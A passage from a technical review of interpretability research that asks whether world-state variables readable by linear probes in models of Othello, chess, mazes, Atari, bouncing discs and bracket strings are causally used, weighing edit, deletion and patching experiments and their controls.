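Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which the whole board becomes readable with the layer at which the legal moves do. For each position, they found the earliest layer where their linear probes read all 64 squares correctly. They then applied the model's final output weights to the activation after each layer, skipping the remaining layers, and found the earliest layer where the top *N* moves were exactly the *N* legal ones. If the model always computed the moves from a complete board, the board should become readable no later than the moves. But from about move 30, halfway through the game, the moves were often readable first, and more often so towards the end.

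A shortcut could explain this. Late in the game few squares are empty, and a growing share of them are legal moves. The model might therefore combine whether a square is empty with something simple about its surroundings, such as whether it lies on the border. Information about which squares are empty is available early, since a linear probe distinguishes empty from occupied squares with 98.9 per cent accuracy right after the first layer's attention step. The scoring also makes such a shortcut more effective, because it supplies *N*. If seven of eight empty squares are legal, a model that ranks the empty squares at random above all others gets the top seven exactly right one time in eight, and if all eight are legal, it gets the top eight right every time.

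But the model still uses the discs. When Nanda and colleagues edited the board in 1,000 positions after move 30, the average error fell to 0.112, compared with 1.988 without an edit. This means the model ranked exactly the right moves at the top in at least 94 per cent of the edited positions, about as many as in the original experiments. If the model looked only at which squares are empty, changing a disc's colour would have had no effect, and the error would have stayed near 1.988.

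Nanda and colleagues suggest that Othello-GPT contains several circuits (parts of the network that each carry out a computation), more than one of which can produce legal moves. Alternatively, simple circuits in the early layers might make a first guess that later layers refine using the board.

Both readings assume that the moves come before the board, but the comparison sets a stricter standard for the board. A probe that reads each square with 99 per cent accuracy will read all 64 correctly only about 53 per cent of the time if its errors are independent. Many of those errors would not matter, because a misread disc may affect no legal move. Nanda and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with two looser standards, one requiring only 90 per cent of the squares to be correct and the other requiring only the discs that make each legal move playable. In end games the moves still often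 came first, so errors on squares that are irrelevant to the moves cannot explain the whole effect.

The probes might still explain part of it, because their accuracy falls late in the game and a linear probe can miss a disc that the model encodes in another form. Nanda and colleagues could not tell whether the model leaves the board incomplete because it has a shortcut, or learned the shortcut because it has trouble completing the board.

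The successful edits show that the model's board record affects its predictions in end games, but not that the record is necessary there. On real positions the shortcut and the board give the same moves, so either might be enough, and an edit repeated at many layers could override the shortcut. A more direct test would be to delete the board record late in the game and check whether the model still predicts legal moves. An average over all positions after move 30 could also hide failures in the last few moves, where the shortcut seems most common. Hazineh and colleagues found that their edits worked less well late in the game, and they suspect that the model then relies on surface statistics. But they edited only one layer, so the two results do not conflict.

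### Bracket depth in Pythia and Mamba

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) compared how well probes could read each layer with how much damage edits to that layer did, in two kinds of pretrained model. These were Pythia, a family of transformer language models, and Mamba, a state-space model that replaces attention with a running state updated at each token. Jiang fine-tuned them to output the nesting depth (the number of brackets still open, from 0 to 10) at each position in a string of brackets. The models were therefore trained directly on the variable that the probes read, unlike Othello-GPT, which never saw a board.

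At each layer Jiang trained a linear probe for depth and then deleted the probe's direction from the activation during a run. With *h* as the activation and *ŵ* as the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the deletion is

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *ŵ*)*ŵ*.

The table shows the resulting loss of accuracy as a percentage of the model's advantage over chance, with the mean and standard deviation over four fine-tuning runs. Layers are numbered from 0.

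| Model | Layer read best | Probe accuracy there | Loss there | Layer hurt most | Loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (12 layers) | 11 | 98.8 | 18.6 ± 3.9 | 7 | 30.2 ± 19.0 |
| Pythia-410M (24 layers) | 22 | 98.8 | 3.8 ± 4.5 | 9 | 21.2 ± 23.0 |
| Mamba-130M (24 layers) | 23 | 99.0 | 0.7 ± 0.6 | 19 | 46.3 ± 19.9 |

In all three models, deleting the probe's direction did the most harm some layers before the probe reached its highest accuracy. Deleting random directions at the same layers did far less harm (0.4 for Pythia-160M at layer 7), so the damage is specific to the probe's direction. But the exact layers are uncertain because the runs differed widely, and in Pythia-410M the standard deviation is larger than the mean. The probe on Pythia-160M was also close to its maximum accuracy from layer 6, so it was nearly as accurate at layer 7 as at layer 11. The contrast is clearest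 in Mamba, where the loss fell from 46.3 to 0.7 over the last four layers while the probe's accuracy rose to its maximum.

Mamba still uses depth at its last layer despite this small loss, because its answer is the depth and its output weights compute that answer from the last layer's activation. Distinguishing eleven depths can take up to ten directions, so after losing one the model can rely on the others. Jiang therefore treats the sweep as a measure of fragility, meaning how much deleting one direction harms a model, and not as a test of whether the model needs the variable. The variable usually survives such a deletion, since a newly trained probe can still recover it.

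Jiang copied the activation at layer 22 of Mamba, at the position of the answer, from a clean run into a corrupted one. This restored 98.4 per cent of the difference in the correct answer's score between the two runs. The activation was therefore almost sufficient for the answer, even though deleting one direction nearby, in the last layers, had little effect.

The comparison also depends on probing and editing the same vector. A Mamba layer returns its own result and the residual stream separately, and the stream after that layer is their sum. The returned stream alone is the vector from one layer earlier. Before Jiang corrected this mismatch, the pretrained Mamba model seemed to have no fragile layer. The layer where the state is easiest to decode can also be the layer where edits do the most damage. On parity, where the model reports whether it has seen an odd or even number of ones, both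 peaks for Pythia-160M are at layer 11, but the loss there is only 3.6 ± 6.4, which is too small and variable to show much about where the model is fragile.

### Locating a fact and changing it

Jiang compares the sweep with an earlier result on stored facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether the layer where a fact appears to be stored is the best place to change it. They tested this on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, using 652 facts that it completed correctly.

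Hase and colleagues used causal tracing to locate a fact. GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The experimenter then swaps the original activations back in at a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the probability returns. To change a fact, they used ROME, which alters one weight matrix in a chosen layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. They scored each edit by how far the probability of the new answer moved towards 1.

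Tracing results and editing success did not rise together, as they should if facts were easiest to change where tracing locates them. Their correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's usual target, and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in ROME's success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8 per cent. However, ROME scored above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, so much of the variance may come from that one layer, and the high scores elsewhere leave little variation for tracing to predict. When the researchers redesigned the editing task to resemble tracing, the two measures became related, but the choice of layer remained the better predictor.

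The comparison with world states is limited because Hase and colleagues changed weights and did not use probes. A fact about the Space Needle is also stored in the weights, whereas a network computes the state of a board anew for each game. But the result shows that a successful edit need not identify where the original information was, because a change at one layer can override information that entered the computation elsewhere.

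### Reading and steering during training

How readable a variable is and how much it affects a model's output can also diverge during training. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, examined six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points between training steps 1,000 and 143,000. The variables were contrasts in the form of an answer, not states of a described world, and some included distracting cues or competing expectations. Linear probes could read them almost perfectly at every model size from step 1,000 onwards, with an AUROC of at least 0.990. This means that a probe ranked a random positive example above a random negative one at least 99 per cent of the time.

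Xun then added the probe's direction to the activation and measured the change in the score of the correct answer relative to its closest rival, using random directions of the same length as a baseline. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, the effect was within two standard deviations of the average for random directions. Four of the other five effects were negative, all within the first 2,000 steps, and one was positive, in the largest model at step 8,000. These exceptions are weak evidence of any real effect, because about two of 48 results would fall outside that range by chance.

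The null results early in training are unsurprising, because the models could not yet do the tasks and an edit had little behaviour to shift. At step 1,000, the 12-billion-parameter model's own answer scores had an AUROC of 0.524, barely above chance. The later null results are more informative, because the same model had reached 0.909 by the last step and steering still had no detectable effect.

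Two features of the experiment limit even this result. The preprint gives no baseline from untrained models, so the early readability may come from the prompts rather than from anything the models learned. The edits were also weak in the larger models. The largest average effect was 0.016, while random pushes in the two largest models typically had effects of about 0.03, so the test could easily have missed an effect of that size. Xun replies that stronger pushes did not help either, but does not list their strengths. A replication on two sizes of OLMo-2, another openly released family of language models, found the same pattern in a weaker form. Xun reports this replication as "weak", the strongest label that rules fixed in advance allowed for fewer than three sizes.

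A deeper limitation is that the best direction for reading a variable may differ from the direction through which the model uses it. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (*v* + *n*, *n*), where *v* is the variable and *n* is unrelated variation, and the output score is the sum of the two numbers, *v* + 2*n*. A linear probe with weights (1, −1) cancels *n* and reads *v* exactly. However, moving the activation along (1, −1) does not change the score, because it raises the first number and lowers the second by the same amount. The model still uses *v*, because adding 1 to *v* on a real input moves the activation along (1, 0) and raises the score by 1.

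## Chess, maze and video-game models: edits with larger or longer consequences

The edits to Othello-GPT changed the legality of about two squares on average, and the researchers scored only the next move. An edit with more consequences is a harder test, because an accidental change to an activation is less likely to get them all right. Removing one chess piece can open a line across the board, adding one passage to a maze can change an entire route, and an object given a new velocity moves farther from its old course at every step.

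### Removing a piece from a chess position

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The models predict the text of each game, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", one character at a time. Training on human games addressed a doubt left by the Othello work. Nanda and colleagues' edits succeeded on a model trained on random games but, according to Karvonen, did poorly on one trained on human games, possibly because it had seen only about 133,000 games.

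The chess models made legal moves more than 99 per cent of the time. For each square, a linear probe distinguished 13 possible contents (nothing, or one of six kinds of piece in either colour). Karvonen trained separate probes for White's turns and Black's turns, which avoids the problem that made the first linear probes on Othello-GPT fail. The best probes classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly, against 74.7 per cent for probes on an untrained network.

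The edit deletes a piece from the model's record of the board and leaves the text of the game alone:

1. Run the model and note which piece its next move would use, for example a white pawn moving from C2 to C3.
2. Take the probe's direction *p* for that piece on that square and subtract it from the activation at several layers, *x* ← *x* − α*p*.
3. Draw five moves from the edited model, in proportion to the probabilities it gives them, and check whether each is legal on the board without the piece.

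The table gives the percentage of legal moves over 5,000 positions:

| Model | Legal with the piece removed | Legal on the real board |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, edited | 92.0 | 85.4 |
| 16 layers, unedited | 40.5 | 99.9 |
| 8 layers, edited | 90.4 | 81.8 |
| 8 layers, unedited | 41.0 | 99.8 |

The unedited baseline is low because the experiment removes the piece that the model was about to move. This also makes the improvement easier to achieve than it looks. Most moves by other pieces stay legal, so an edit that only stopped the model from choosing that piece would score well even if the model still treated the square as occupied.

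The results for the real board show that the edit does more than that. Of the edited 16-layer model's moves, 92.0 per cent were legal on the board with the piece removed, but only 85.4 per cent were legal on the real board. At least 6.6 per cent of its moves were therefore legal only because the piece was gone, and in these the model treated the square as empty. For example, a queen on D3 can move to C2 once the C2 pawn is removed. For the 8-layer model, the figure is at least 8.6 per cent.

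The edit was not perfectly precise, because removing the C2 pawn also made the probes read the other pawns less distinctly. Karvonen then tried a range of values of α for each move and, about 98 per cent of the time, found one that gave a legal move. Many of the earlier failures may therefore have come from edits of the wrong size. But the search used the legality check to choose α, so 98 per cent is an upper limit rather than a fair score.

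Editing a single well-chosen layer of the 8-layer model worked almost as well as editing several. The success rate was 7.7 per cent at the first layer, 85.5 per cent at the fifth and 42.5 per cent at the eighth. Without an edit, the rate was 41.0 per cent, so editing the first layer damaged the model's play and editing the last barely helped. As in Othello-GPT, edits worked best in the middle layers.

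### Making a chess model play better

Human games also vary in the players' skill. A linear probe on the 16-layer model distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 69.3 per cent on an untrained network. To edit the model's estimate of skill, Karvonen averaged its activations over 2,000 games between strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games between weak ones.

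Adding the resulting skill vector raised the 16-layer model's score against the weakest level of Stockfish, a chess program, from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent in games that began with 20 random moves. From the normal starting position, adding the vector raised the score only from 69.6 to 72.3 per cent, and subtracting it lowered the score to 11.9 per cent. The gains are better evidence than the drop, because many kinds of damage would make a model lose. Random opening moves look like weak play, and the skill probe classed 99.4 per cent of such games as low-skill. The vector may work by cancelling a low skill estimate that had led the model to imitate weak players.

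The change in skill affects a whole game, but Karvonen added the vector at every character, so the experiment doesn't show whether a single edit would last.

### Which chess edits fail

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, tested piece removal on a much larger scale. They trained a 12-layer transformer on 94 million Lichess games, using one token for the square a piece leaves and another for the square it enters. They scored the edits by the total probability the model assigns to legal tokens. Unlike the top-*N* score for Othello, this score drops whenever the model assigns any probability to an illegal move.

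Across about 498,000 edits, the model gave 88.8 per cent of its probability to tokens that were legal on the edited board, compared with about 41 per cent without an edit. Random vectors of the same length left the model's top choice unchanged 98.75 per cent of the time, so the effect depends on the probe's direction and not just on the vector's length. The method could also change several squares at once. After the opening moves e4 and d5, the model gave 75.8 per cent of the probability to capturing Black's pawn. When Davis and colleagues edited the model's internal record of the board, placing Black's pawns so that White's e4 pawn was blocked, the model gave moves by that pawn almost no probability.

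Edits worked best at layers 3 to 7. Changes to the token embeddings or to layer 1 had very little effect, and edits became less successful after layer 7, although probe accuracy peaked at layers 7 and 8. The researchers' explanation matches the one for Othello-GPT, that early edits come before the model has encoded the board and late edits come after it has used that encoding. At layer 3 the probe still misread a tenth of the squares, so an edit can work before probe accuracy reaches its peak.

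The size of the intervention also mattered. Davis and colleagues made each vector half as long as the normalised activation. Much shorter vectors had little effect, and vectors more than ten times as long made the model output nonsense.

Davis and colleagues also tried adding an activation from six tokens later in the same game, rescaled to the same length as the other edits. Tokens legal on the original board then received only 55.0 per cent of the probability, and tokens legal on the later board received 62.0 per cent. The researchers conclude that such an activation carries too much information. Adding it also mixes two boards and two turns, since six tokens normally make three moves and so leave the other player to move. The result is therefore not evidence against swaps that replace part of an activation.

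Removing a black queen from White's back row worked worst, especially on a1. Black's pawns turn into queens on this row, but these promotions are rare, making up about one token in a thousand. Most of the model's own illegal moves came immediately after them. Davis and colleagues suspect the two weaknesses are connected. If the model represents promoted pieces poorly, subtracting the usual queen direction may leave much of that muddled representation in place.

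Every turn of a Rubik's Cube is legal, so edits to a model's representation of the cube can't be scored by whether its moves are legal. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) instead counted an edit as successful only if the model's top move was good for the edited cube and not for the real one. Edits succeeded more often in models that had explicitly learned to model the cube, either before learning to solve it or at the same time. Training can therefore affect how strongly a model's moves depend on its representation of the cube.

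### Opening and closing passages in a maze

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) edited models that write out a whole route through a maze, one cell at a time. The input lists, in random order, every pair of neighbouring cells joined by a passage, with a semicolon after each pair, followed by the start and the target. The training mazes had no loops, so each had a single solution. The input contains the full state of the maze, unlike in Othello, but the model still has to combine many separate connections into a route.

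The paper examines two six-layer models with about 19 million weights each, nicknamed Terry, which solved 94.3 per cent of mazes, and Stan, which solved 96.6 per cent. Stan encodes token order with a learned vector for each position, while Terry uses rotary embeddings, which make attention depend on the distance between tokens. In both models, attention in the first layer copies the two cells of a connection to the semicolon that follows them.

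Spies and colleagues looked for the directions that encode connections by training sparse autoencoders on the activations after the first layer. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for a single recognisable fact.

The features are not labeled in advance, so the researchers then had to work out which ones were relevant. For each connection, they trained a decision tree, a classifier that applies a series of yes-or-no tests, to tell from the features at a semicolon whether that connection had just appeared. The tests in the tree identified the relevant features. Terry had one feature for each connection, while Stan used two together, one specific to the connection and one shared across all connections.

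To add a passage, Spies and colleagues set its feature to the highest value they had observed. They did this at every semicolon, because a passage missing from the list has no semicolon of its own. To remove a passage, they set its feature to zero. They then checked whether the path the model wrote fitted the altered maze, using 200 examples for each passage.

Adding passages worked more often than removing them. The researchers suggest that the model relies more on signs that a connection is present than on their absence. Differences between the two edits could also contribute. Adding a passage writes the signal at every semicolon, and a 6 × 6 maze can have 35 of them. Removing a passage changes little outside a single semicolon, because the feature is already almost always zero elsewhere. Removal also leaves both cells in the input, so later layers might still recover the connection from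 them. This would be redundant encoding, which the experiment did not test for.

The comparison depends on Terry, because testing removal requires a maze with an extra connection, and Stan could not solve such mazes even without an edit. Stan had learned a vector for each position in the sequence, and it failed when a list was longer than those in its training data.

But Stan could sometimes use an extra connection when the researchers added it internally. When they switched on the feature for a new connection and kept the input at its normal length, Stan's path fit the altered maze in 35 per cent of cases. The later layers could therefore sometimes, though not usually, plan a route through more connections than the model could read from its input. When a model fails on an input, some stages of its computation may still work, and an edit can test the later stages separately.

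Spies and colleagues consider sparse autoencoders better suited than linear probes to finding such features. They attribute earlier failures to edit maze models with probes to codes like Stan's, where editing along a probe's single direction would also disturb the shared feature. Davis and colleagues also tried edit directions from sparse autoencoders in chess, but legal tokens still received only about 41 per cent of the probability, almost the same as with no edit. They argue that nothing in training an autoencoder only to rebuild activations makes it separate pieces and squares the way chess does. The maze and chess results may differ because the activation at a semicolon in a maze mainly has to describe one connection, while a single chess activation has to describe 64 squares.

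### Moving the ball in a simulated Atari game

IRIS is a transformer that simulates Atari video games. It converts each frame into 16 tokens and predicts the tokens of later frames. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed a version trained on Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Linear probes explained 85 per cent of the variation in the ball's horizontal position and over 99 per cent of the variation in the paddle's. But the paddle is a poor test of what the model learned, because a linear probe on the raw pixels predicts its position almost as well.

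Zhang then pushed the layer 5 activation along each probe's direction by varying amounts and measured the change in the next-token predictions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Larger pushes produced larger changes, with a correlation of 0.97 for both coordinates of the ball and for the paddle. Zhang takes this as confirmation that IRIS uses these representations.

But almost any direction could produce such a correlation. The divergence is zero without a push and cannot be negative, so for small pushes it grows roughly as

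KL ≈ *c*α²,

where *c* depends on how sensitive the output is to that direction. For values of α spread evenly from zero upwards, the correlation between α and α² is √15/4, or about 0.97, whatever the value of *c*. A random direction with a tiny effect could therefore score as highly as one that the model depends on.

The size of the effect would be more informative, but judging it requires a baseline from random directions, which the paper does not report. At α = 40, the divergence was about 0.002 for the ball and 0.033 for the paddle. Zhang suggests that the model relies more on the paddle, but equal pushes along the two directions may not move the ball and the paddle by the same distance.

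More fundamentally, the divergence measures how much the prediction changed, not whether it changed correctly. Moving the ball to the left, erasing it or scrambling the bricks could all give the same value. An edit would show that IRIS uses the ball's recorded position only if the predicted frame showed the ball in its new place and the following frames showed it bouncing from there.

### One edit followed by twelve steps

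Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, required an edit to produce a correct rollout, a series of predictions in which the model continues from its own previous state. The setting, two discs bouncing off each other and the walls of a square box, is much simpler than an Atari game. The model is recurrent, so it carries a single state of 192 numbers from one step to the next. The test is strict because the model has no access to earlier parts of the sequence, edited or unedited. In the maze experiments, by contrast, the edited semicolons were available at every step of the path.

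The edit changes the velocity of one disc. To build it, Liu and Chen ran the model on 1,024 pairs of histories that differed only in one velocity at the last observation, and recorded the difference between the two resulting states. They extracted the few directions that best captured these differences, then fitted a linear formula that calculates how much to add along each direction from the current positions, the current velocities and the requested change. In a test, the experimenter adds the resulting vector once and lets the model run for twelve steps with no further observations or corrections.

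A rollout is stronger evidence than a shift in the next prediction because errors and omissions show up over time. The largest edit changes a disc's velocity by 0.264, and each step lasts 0.25 units of time. After one step, the disc should be 0.066 from where it would have been without the edit. After twelve steps, if it hits nothing, it should be 0.79 away, which is more than its diameter. An edit that changed only the model's output for the disc's position could get the first step right, but the displacement would not keep growing like this. If the discs collide, the model must also compute a new collision.

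To pass, an edit had to keep all five types of error within fixed limits in at least 80 per cent of runs, both among runs with collisions and among runs without them. The errors covered the changed velocity, quantities that follow from it immediately, the twelve-step path, variables that should not change immediately, and consistency with the laws of motion. The researchers first confirmed that the model could simulate the new motion when given the changed velocity in its input. Otherwise, an edit might have failed only because the model simulated the motion poorly.

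Edits using one or two directions failed, and the smallest number that passed was four. Liu and Chen then fixed the method and applied it to three newly trained models. Two passed, while the third met the limits in 97.3 per cent of runs with collisions but only 71.1 per cent of those without. Random pushes of the same size failed in all three models. The controls with no edit, an edit to the wrong disc or an edit at the wrong time also gave negative results, as required. A linear approximation of the model's dynamics suggested that after one step less than 3 per cent of the edit's effect remained within the original four directions and the rest had spread through the state, as it should if the model was calculating with it.

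The experiment does not start from a probe, so it does not show that a direction for reading velocity would also work for changing it. The model was trained partly on trajectories with sudden changes of velocity, and it received velocities directly as input. Both would make a usable internal representation of velocity more likely.

Without the controls, the position edits would have counted as successes. Liu and Chen tried to shift a disc by 0.05 to 0.20, and the rollouts met the accuracy requirement in all three models they tested. Rollouts with no edit or with a random push also met it, because the shifts were too small to measure with this score. If a disc stays 0.20 from its intended position for the whole run, the average error is about 0.10 to 0.13 on the paper's scale, well below the 0.29 limit for velocity edits without collisions.

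## Bracket-matching transformers: nesting depth that can be read but is not needed

A string of nested brackets is a much smaller world than a chess game, and it is easy to work out which facts about it determine the next token. Every bracket that opens has to close later, and the one that opened last has to close first. The table follows the string ( [ ] { } ) token by token:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
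|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | ( | [ | ] | { | ( | ) | } | ) |
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Tokens back to the matching opener | | | 1 | | | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Most recent unclosed bracket | ( at 1 | [ at 2 | ( at 1 | { at 4 | ( at 5 | { at 4 | ( at 1 | none |

The most recent unclosed bracket determines which closing bracket can come next. Computer scientists call it the top of the stack, picturing the open brackets as a pile from which only the top one can be removed. Depth, the number of brackets still open, does not determine the closing bracket. The depth is 2 after both token 2 and token 6, but the correct closing bracket is ] in one case and } in the other.

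Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers to predict the next token in bracket strings with 20 types of bracket and a maximum depth of 10. The models had two layers, one attention head per layer and activations of 16, 32 or 64 numbers. The main score was long-distance accuracy, the share of closing brackets a model predicts correctly when the opener is at least ten positions back. The base models scored between 98.2 and 100 per cent. Models trained on four harder variants of the task, with 20 to 40 types of bracket and maximum depths of 10 to 18, scored above 99.8 per cent.

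### Reading depth, distance and the top of the stack

The researchers trained a linear probe for depth on the output of the second and last layer. For distance, they trained a linear map so that the gap between two mapped activations would match the number of steps between the two brackets in the tree formed by the nesting. In ([{}]), for example, the outer brackets are five positions apart in the sequence but only two steps apart in the tree.

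For the top of the stack, they looked directly at the model's attention. At each position, an attention head computes a query vector *q* and scores every available position *j* by taking the dot product of *q* with that position's key vector, *s*ⱼ = *q* · *k*ⱼ. Softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head mixes information from those positions in proportion to the weights. When the 64-number base models had to predict a closing bracket, the second layer placed a weight of about 0.98 to 0.997 on the matching opener, compared with about 0.013 if all the weights had been equal.

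Sharma and colleagues report that all three variables are decodable early in training. In the 64-number base model, task accuracy, the depth probe and the attention weight had all levelled off by step 5,000 of 500,000. The depth probe's predictions correlated with the true depth at 0.67 and explained 44 per cent of its variance. The distance probe's correlation was only 0.35, and its squared errors were larger than those from always guessing the average distance, so calling distance decodable in this model overstates the result.

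### Deleting depth and blocking one attention link

Deleting the depth directions from the activations of the harder variants did not lower long-distance accuracy. The researchers contrast this result with the correlation of 0.67, but that figure comes from the base model. Probes explained between 71 and 89 per cent of the variance in depth in the harder variants, so the gap between how well depth can be decoded and how much the models use it is larger than 0.67 suggests.

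To test the attention pattern, Sharma and colleagues used attention knockout. They set the score *s*ⱼ for the matching opener to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight exactly zero and leaves the rest of the model alone. Long-distance accuracy fell by an average of 0.967, compared with 0.014 when they blocked a random link. Subtracting the drop from each variant's original accuracy shows how complete the failure was:

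| Bracket types | Maximum depth | Variance in depth explained | Accuracy with link blocked | Accuracy of guessing the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 89% | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| 30 | 14 | 85% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 40 | 10 | 71% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| 40 | 18 | 72% | 2.7% | 2.5% |

Without this link, the models did about as well as guessing a bracket type at random. No other route supplied the type, and no later part of the network compensated for the loss.

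The random link is a weak control, though. The opener holds about 98 per cent of the attention, so a random link usually holds almost none, and removing it changes little. Besides withholding information, a knockout also increases the weight on the remaining links. The weights must still add up to 1, so blocking an opener with a weight of 0.983 multiplies every other weight by about 59, and the head then copies in a mixture of irrelevant brackets.

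Activation patching avoids this problem. The researchers changed the type of one opening bracket, kept the cases where this made the model predict the wrong closing bracket, and copied activations from the original run into the altered one. Copying any activation from before the second layer's attention, at the position where the model predicts the closing bracket, restored nothing. Copying the activation from just after that attention restored the right answer every time. Sharma and colleagues point out that this perfect recovery is guaranteed, because no later step brings in information from other positions. But the complete failure of the earlier copies shows that the bracket type reaches this position through the second layer's attention. This experiment does not test depth, because changing a bracket's type leaves every depth the same.

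### Unused at the output, but possibly used upstream

The depth deletion apparently took place after the second layer, at the same point where the probe read depth. By then both rounds of attention are over and only the output weights remain. The null result therefore suggests that the output weights do not need the deleted directions to produce the right closing bracket. It does not test whether the second layer's attention needed depth to find the opener.

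It could plausibly need it. Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, constructed a two-layer transformer that generates such strings by using depth to look up the opener. In its first layer, attention gives equal weight to every token so far. Each opener contributes +1 and each closer −1, so the result at position *i* is the depth divided by *i*. A feed-forward network converts this into a vector **d**ᵢ of two numbers that is the same for equal depths and points in a different direction for each depth. The second layer then scores position *j* as

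score(*i*, *j*) = 20*D*² (**d**ᵢ · **d**ⱼ) + *j*/*n* + 2*o*ⱼ,

where *D* is the maximum depth, *n* is the length of the string, and *o*ⱼ is 1 for an opener and 0 for a closer. The first term favours positions at the same depth, the last favours openers, and *j*/*n* breaks ties in favour of the most recent.

In the example string, with *D* = 3 and *n* = 8, the query is at position 6, where the depth is 2. Two openers have the same depth, [ at position 2 and { at position 4. They score 182.25 and 182.5, and no other position scores above 181. The network attends to the highest-scoring position, which holds {, and can therefore predict }.

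After this lookup, the network needs depth only to check whether the string has reached the maximum depth, where no further bracket may open. Deleting depth at that point would leave the choice of closing bracket intact, but deleting it one layer earlier would prevent the network from finding the right opener. Changing the depth at position 6 from 2 to 3 at that earlier layer would send attention to the ( at position 5, and the network would predict ) instead of }.

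An experiment in an appendix to the 2026 study gives some evidence on whether the trained models work this way. Sharma and colleagues removed the directions found by their probes from the query and key vectors, then recomputed the second layer's attention. With 8, 16 and 32 directions removed, the weight on the matching opening bracket fell by 0.78, 0.82 and 0.89. Removing them from only the queries or only the keys also substantially impaired attention. The researchers conclude that the attention mechanism probably uses the decodable geometry. If so, their description of depth and distance as "not causally necessary" holds only for the last step of the computation.

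This evidence is suggestive at best. The appendix reports no result for removing random directions from the queries and keys, and deleting 8 to 32 dimensions from vectors this small could disrupt attention regardless of what those dimensions encoded. The evidence also does not separate depth from distance. A linear regression for depth produces a single direction, so the larger sets of deleted directions probably came from the distance probe. A cleaner experiment would change the recorded depth after the first layer and check whether attention moves to the opening bracket that fits the new depth.

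A depth count like the one in the first layer of Yao and colleagues' network might also explain why the depth probes transferred badly. When the 2026 researchers trained probes on strings of up to 64 tokens and tested them on strings of at least 128, the correlation fell to 0.18, although the model's long-distance accuracy stayed above 99 per cent. If an activation carries depth divided by position, a depth of 3 appears as 0.3 at position 10 but 0.02 at position 150. A linear probe fitted to short strings would then give wrong depths for long ones, even though the model still encoded depth.

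### Why random deletions did more damage

In most ablation studies, deleting random directions is the harmless baseline. Here it was worse than deleting the distance probe's own directions. The table gives the average change in long-distance accuracy in the base model:

| Directions removed, out of 64 | Distance probe's directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | −0.197 |
| 4 | −0.006 | −0.301 |
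| 8 | −0.015 | −0.485 |
| 16 | −0.316 | −0.625 |
| 32 | −0.458 | −0.751 |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the probe's directions have no special causal role, but they do not explain why random ones matter so much. One likely reason is that the last activation has only 64 numbers to specify which of 20 closing brackets fits. The answer is probably spread over many directions, so deleting random ones will usually remove part of it. Bracket type is irrelevant to distance, so training would steer a distance probe away from the directions that carry the answer.

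The activations may also hardly vary along the probe's directions. Jiang warns that deleting such a direction removes very little, whether or not the model uses the variable. The depth results provide limited evidence of this. The full probe explained 44 per cent of the variance in depth, but only 8 per cent when the researchers restricted it to the ten directions of greatest variation. Most of what the probe reads therefore lies outside those ten directions.

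The first three rows show that the output does not depend on up to eight of the distance probe's directions, but the probe uses as many as 32, so the model may still need distance. Removing 16 or 32 directions lowered accuracy, but very unevenly across runs. At 32 directions the mean drop and its standard deviation are both 0.458, as they would be if accuracy collapsed in half the runs and stayed the same in the other half. The researchers go too far in saying that the sweep rules out a record of distance spread over many directions, because they report no new probe trained after the deletion. Jiang found that in similar models such a probe can still read the supposedly deleted variable.

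Another result in the appendices shows how little this kind of deletion can reveal. A probe on the last activation identified the type of the most recent unclosed bracket with 100 per cent accuracy. The output weights must use this information, because they compute the closing bracket from that activation alone. Yet deleting the direction found by the probe did much less damage than blocking the attention link. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the model uses the top of the stack in its attention pattern and not in the residual stream. But attention can affect the output only through what it writes to the residual stream. A simpler explanation is that bracket type, like depth in Mamba's last layer, occupies many directions, and the deletion left most of them in place. If the method can miss a variable that the output certainly uses, its null result for depth is weaker evidence than it appears.

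### A bracket task whose answer depends on depth

The same kind of deletion has a large effect when depth determines the answer. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Singh, 2026) studied strings in which each type of bracket has to balance by itself but different types can overlap, as in ( [ ) ]. A closing bracket can come next whenever its own type has a depth above zero, regardless of which bracket opened last. *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn, 2025) had already shown that probes can read these separate depths from transformers trained on such strings.

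Singh trained one-layer models to predict the set of tokens that could come next. He then deleted the main direction of a depth probe from the final activations and passed the result to the output weights. The share of strings with correct predictions at every position fell to nearly zero. The share of individual positions predicted correctly fell less, because one mistake is enough to fail a whole string. Deleting random directions had no effect, which shows that the output weights rely on the depth direction.

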